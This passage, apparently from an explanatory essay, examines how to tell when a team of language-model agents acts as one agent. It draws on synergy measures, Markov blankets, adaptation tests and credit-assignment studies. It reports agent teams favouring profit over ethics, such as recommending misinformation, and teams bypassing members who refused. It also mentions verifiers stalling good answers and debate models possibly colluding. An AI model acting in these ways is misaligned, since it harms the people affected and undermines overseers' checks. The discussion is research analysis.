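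Researchers could apply the same checks to the Assistant. They would look for the part of the network's state that represents the character's aim, replace it with another character's aim, and predict how the model would behave in new kinds of conversation. Correct predictions would be good evidence that we can predict and control the model at the level of the character. To find out whether the character pursues that aim, researchers would also have to change what its actions achieve and see whether it adapts.

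## What the tools show in systems of several models

When several models work together, the team is another candidate for the agent. An operator can run many copies of one model, which have the same weights but read different text. One instance, the *orchestrator*, can divide a task among subordinates and assemble their results. Different models can also exchange messages, as when one company's model checks code written by another's. People can do part of the work too.

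Large systems combine these arrangements. In September 2026, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that OpenAI had set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The agents solved it in about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they all ran on one internal model and could message only members of their own group. The agent here might be one instance, a group, all the groups together, or the groups plus the staff who ran them. OpenAI's account contains no measurements that would help us choose among these, so the best evidence comes from much smaller teams.

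### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten language-model agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

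The group fails if every agent follows the obvious strategy of halving the remaining range. Suppose the target is 123. All ten agents guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then guess 12, for a total of 120, which is too low. A few rounds later they have found that 12 is too low and 13 is too high, and they are stuck. To win, three agents must guess 13 while the other seven guess 12, but they have no way to arrange who guesses which number.

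Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the *plain* condition, agents received the rules and a recommendation to halve the range. In the *persona* condition, each agent also received a short biography, such as one of a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the *theory-of-mind* condition, agents had personas, and Riedl also told them to consider, as a secondary approach, what others might guess and how to complement them. Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models.

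Riedl used the group's total error as the macro variable V and each agent's distance from an equal share of the target as the parts, and sorted both into "high" and "low". One measure was the Ψ criterion. Another, *emergence capacity*, was the synergy that two agents' present guesses have about the pair's next guesses, taken as the median over all pairs. A third, *stability*, was the information that three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error, divided by that error's entropy. Riedl also used a separate statistical test for lasting differences between agents.

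Short recordings can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the scores with null models. One swapped guesses between agents within each round, which destroys any stable roles. Another shuffled short blocks of rounds, which breaks longer connections between past and future. A stricter baseline used simulated agents that simply halve the range.

| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
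| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ψ after correction | Above zero (p < 0.001) | Above zero (p < 0.001) | Above zero (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Stability | Indistinguishable from zero | Indistinguishable from zero | Above zero (p < 0.001) |
| Groups with lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |
| Success | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

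The evidence for synergy is mixed. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant Ψ, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling the groups. The effect of the prompts also depends on the null model. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and used the simulated agents as the baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups showed significant emergence capacity. When Riedl instead corrected for linear trends, all groups except the theory-of-mind groups showed it.

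The result for stability is clearer. Thinking about the other agents made a group's next error much easier to predict from its members' guesses. But adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction, so Riedl attributes the stability mainly to alignment between pairs.

Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds did better (p = 0.014), though neither measure predicted success by itself. This fits the game, in which agents need a common aim but different guesses. Among the other models, Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14% of its games in any condition, while Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 won between 51% and 75%. All four did better with personas than without, but adding the theory-of-mind instruction to the personas lowered the success rate in three of them. Qwen3 often repeated the same reasoning about how one number could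 be too low and the next too high, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

The experiment shows that copies of one model can develop different roles without communicating, and that a prompt can change how they coordinate. It doesn't show that the group has a goal of its own, because every agent's prompt stated the goal and Riedl chose to measure the group's error against that target. All ten agents also responded to the same public feedback, which can align them even if none takes account of the others. Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in very simple systems.

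To test whether the group has a goal, an experimenter could change how guesses affect the total halfway through a game, for example by counting each guess as 50 minus its value. Agents that kept lowering their guesses after "too high" would then push the total further up. If the group worked out the change and recovered, that would be some evidence that it was pursuing the target. Riedl varied the prompts but not the effects of the guesses.

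### When is a team more than its members?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that claims about emergence in AI should rest on information decomposition. Researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for many different things, including any case in which a team outperforms its members, so their claims are hard to compare or even dispute. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task.

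Riedl and Rosas are right that better performance is weak evidence of anything collective. If one agent solves 20% of problems, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 89% of the time, with no coordination. But finding synergy about the outcome doesn't rule out independent attempts. Suppose two agents that never communicate each solve half of all problems, and the team succeeds if either does. The team's success is then an OR gate, the mirror image of an AND gate. The two redundancy formulas we applied to the AND gate give 0.189 or 0.5 bits of synergy here, and a method that Riedl and Rosas demonstrate gives 0.311. All of this synergy comes from the rule for scoring the team. Their practical advice deals with this problem better than the synergy criterion does, because they ask researchers to show that interaction produced the synergy and to compare it with a suitable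 null model.

The choice of redundancy formula can also create synergy where there is no interaction. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its last "high" or "low" guess with probability 0.9. Williams and Beer's formula, which can count equal amounts of information as shared information, gives 0.53 bits of synergy between them. Riedl used this formula for emergence capacity, and the alternative used as a check gives the same wrong answer here. Riedl and Rosas now recommend a second measure from a different family that can give a different result.

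Pairwise estimates can also miss synergy. In the system of three random bits whose parity usually persists, Ψ is 0.53 bits, but the current state of any two bits doesn't help predict their future, so emergence capacity is zero. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this limit, and accept that the theory does not specify the parts, the target or the timescale.

Riedl and Rosas apply the same argument to people working with models, using a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann. With an AI's help, people improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. If the AI prompts someone to use knowledge they already had, Riedl and Rosas count the gain as synergy. By that standard, a reminder card shown on half the questions could also produce synergy, because the person succeeds only if they know the fact and see the card. For locating an agent, it may matter more that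 only the person appeared to adapt, not the AI.

### Ten copies that always agree

Synergy requires parts that differ, so it is a poor guide to a team of identical copies. Suppose an operator runs ten instances of one model, each setting prices at a different online shop. Every day all ten make the same choice, "high" or "low", and they repeat the previous day's choice with probability 0.9. Like the ten copies of one bit, they have a Ψ far below zero (−4.78 bits), and correcting for redundancy raises it only to zero.

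Zero is correct as a measure of synergy, but these ten instances might also be the clearest case of one agent with many bodies. To find out, we first need to know why they agree, which we can test by giving one of them false information about demand.

| Why the instances agree | Effect of misleading the first instance | Effect of misleading the fourth instance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They have the same weights and read the same news | Only the first changes its price | Only the fourth changes its price |
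| The other nine copy the first | All ten change | None changes |
| They take a majority vote | None changes | None changes |

Of the three arrangements, only the vote has synergy when we decompose effective information (EI). With three instances, it has 1 − (3 × 0.189) = 0.43 bits. A leader with nine followers could be at least as unified as a committee, so we can't use even this better measure of synergy to count agents.

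Instances can also agree while having different goals. Each instance might aim to sell as much as possible at its own shop, or all ten might aim to maximise total sales. While the shops serve separate towns, both goals lead to the same prices. If the shops begin competing for the same customers, instances with the shared goal won't undercut one another, while instances with separate goals may start a price war. The weights are identical in both cases, so shared weights don't guarantee a shared goal.

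Real instances also diverge. In Riedl's plain condition, agents with the same weights and opening prompt made different guesses because models choose tokens partly at random, and each agent then read its own history. Convergence does not show that agents are responding to each other. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that pairs of agents converged about as much as pairs of people did, but with little of the mutual adjustment seen in people.

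### Do messages form a Markov blanket?

The instances in a team often affect one another only through text, which makes their message log a natural candidate for a Markov blanket. Whether the log separates two instances depends on what else we hold fixed.

Suppose two instances have the same known weights, unrelated private instructions and independent random choices of tokens. By a standard result in the theory of communication, if we know every message between them, learning one instance's private instructions gives us no further information about the other's. We need the whole log, not just the latest message, for the same reason that a blanket defined over paths can work when one defined at an instant fails.

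Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator switched both instances to a newer version overnight. The new version double-checks 90% of its work and the old one 10%, and neither version's messages show this. If we don't know which version is running, finding that one instance double-checked a task makes it more likely that the other did too. Whether one instance double-checked and whether the other did have 0.32 bits of mutual information that don't appear in the log, and this falls to zero once we know the version.

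Shared inputs cause the same problem. Partway through the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version of the model. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group, then put them into the other groups' prompts. Someone who had only the agents' messages might have seen several groups change direction together, although the groups had sent each other no messages.

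We can repair the blanket by adding the weights and shared prompts to it, but whether we should depends on the question. We can treat the weights as fixed if we are replacing one instance and want to know how the rest will respond. But if we want to know whether one instance will catch another's mistakes, we should allow for weaknesses in the weights that we don't yet know about, because a blind spot in one copy is probably present in the other.

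Even a repaired blanket doesn't pick out a team, because every subset of the 10,000 instances has one.

The border can also move when people are involved. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, suggest that handing a task to software shrinks a person's Markov blanket, because the person stops attending to some inputs and controlling some actions. They propose detecting these shifts from data, but their paper is purely theoretical. Any such method would have to deal with shared inputs, such as a calendar that both the person and the software read.

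### Who changes policy when the task changes?

We can apply the adaptation test to a team by changing the effects of its output. Suppose a shop's owner asks an orchestrator to reduce complaints about late parcels. The orchestrator has one instance write apologies and another issue refunds. Refunds reduce complaints at first, but once people hear about them, each refund leads to several false claims.

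| Response to the change | Smallest system shown to adapt |
| --- | --- |
| The refund instance sees that complaints are rising and stops issuing refunds | The refund instance |
| The refund instance carries on, but the orchestrator sees the figures and reassigns it | The orchestrator |
| No instance sees the figures, but the owner reads a monthly report and rewrites the instructions | The team together with its owner |
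| Nobody responds | None |

If several of them respond, we should test each one while keeping the others from changing. Otherwise, if an owner steps in quickly, we could miss that the orchestrator would have adapted a day later. The result also depends on what information each one receives. Showing the refund instance the complaint figures might move it from the second row to the first without any change to its weights, so we should tell an instance what has changed before concluding that it can't adapt.

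*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves that if no member's policy responds to changes elsewhere in the system, the group can't be a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose own policy responds to such changes. The proof requires a group description that keeps different inputs separate. Suppose the refund instance always refunds late parcels and never refunds damaged ones, but our description records both as "complaints". If the share of late parcels rises from 20% to 80%, so does the refund rate. The team then seems to have changed its policy, although its only rule hasn't changed.

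In the Navier–Stokes project, the clearest changes of policy came from people. After nearly 100 agents solved the related Euler problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff had also asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others to disprove it. Both tasks served the staff's aim of settling the question. A border around the 10,000 agents would therefore leave out the people who coordinated them. The agents may well have adapted to one another's results too, but OpenAI reports no experiment that separates their contribution from the staff's.

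Training can also adapt a team over longer periods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists eight levels at which developers can assign credit for a result, from the whole team down to a single token. They can even reward an orchestrator's decision to create another agent. Rewarding only the team's result pushes every member towards it, while rewarding each role separately may teach a member to do its own job well at the team's expense.

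### Measuring a team's goals

This conflict can arise without further training. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which a member puts its role ahead of the overall task. For example, a verifier may hold up a team that already has a good answer by accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. A team may therefore produce a result that matches nobody's goal.

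Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model. The 12 tasks set business aims against ethical ones. In one, the system had to recommend news articles, and those containing misinformation attracted more views. On average, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers excluded refusals. A language model did most of the grading for the ten consulting tasks, but human ratings of 74 proposals showed the same gap.

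The transcripts suggest two reasons. Members working on narrow parts of a task lost sight of ethical limits on the task as a whole. And when some members refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. This looks like a team pursuing profit despite resistance from its members, but it could also happen if each member only wanted to finish its own part and wrote to whoever replied. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change the task so that bypassing a refusing member reduced profit, and see whether the team stopped doing it.

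*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* offers a more direct measure, which is how well we can predict a group's response to changes by treating it as one agent. The paper simulates 1,000 citizens in five countries, where each country votes on how much to pollute. It changes the citizens' preferences and trains a neural network to translate the changes into preferences for each country as a whole, then compares the resulting predictions with a baseline that ignores the changes.

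| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
| --- | --- |
| It maximises its citizens' total welfare | −95.0% |
| It takes the median vote | −88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | +9.3% |

The welfare rule was almost guaranteed to succeed, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives exactly the form that the model assumes for a country. The median vote is better evidence that a group can behave like one agent without being designed to fit the model. The random rule is a weak control, since no translation of preferences could predict who will be chosen.

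The paper suggests applying this method to debates in which language models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters colluded, they might form a collective agent with some other goal. The paper doesn't test the method on language models.

### Dividing responsibility

Other researchers ask which member was responsible for a result. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents that Matter* that the answer depends on whether members are removed or have their models replaced. In a planning task based on Minecraft, credit in a centrally orchestrated team was concentrated on a few members, especially the orchestrator, when members were removed, but was spread much more evenly when each member's model was replaced with a different one. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal shares, the scores were 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for replacement. Removing an orchestrator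 can stop a team from working at all, while replacing its model leaves the role in place. Lu and colleagues also asked language models to judge what would happen without a given member, and the models' predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases.

Assigning blame also requires a view about who should have done what. If one instance invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes the failure to the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until then. *AUDITA* (2026) borrows the elements of negligence law, which are duty, breach, causation and harm. It cites a benchmark on which the best methods using a language model as a judge identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Some failures may have no decisive step, since, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, a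 team can behave in ways that none of its members does alone.

Asking the models themselves is unlikely to settle which level of the system is the agent. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, the models' judgments about who was responsible had little connection with how much they had compromised.
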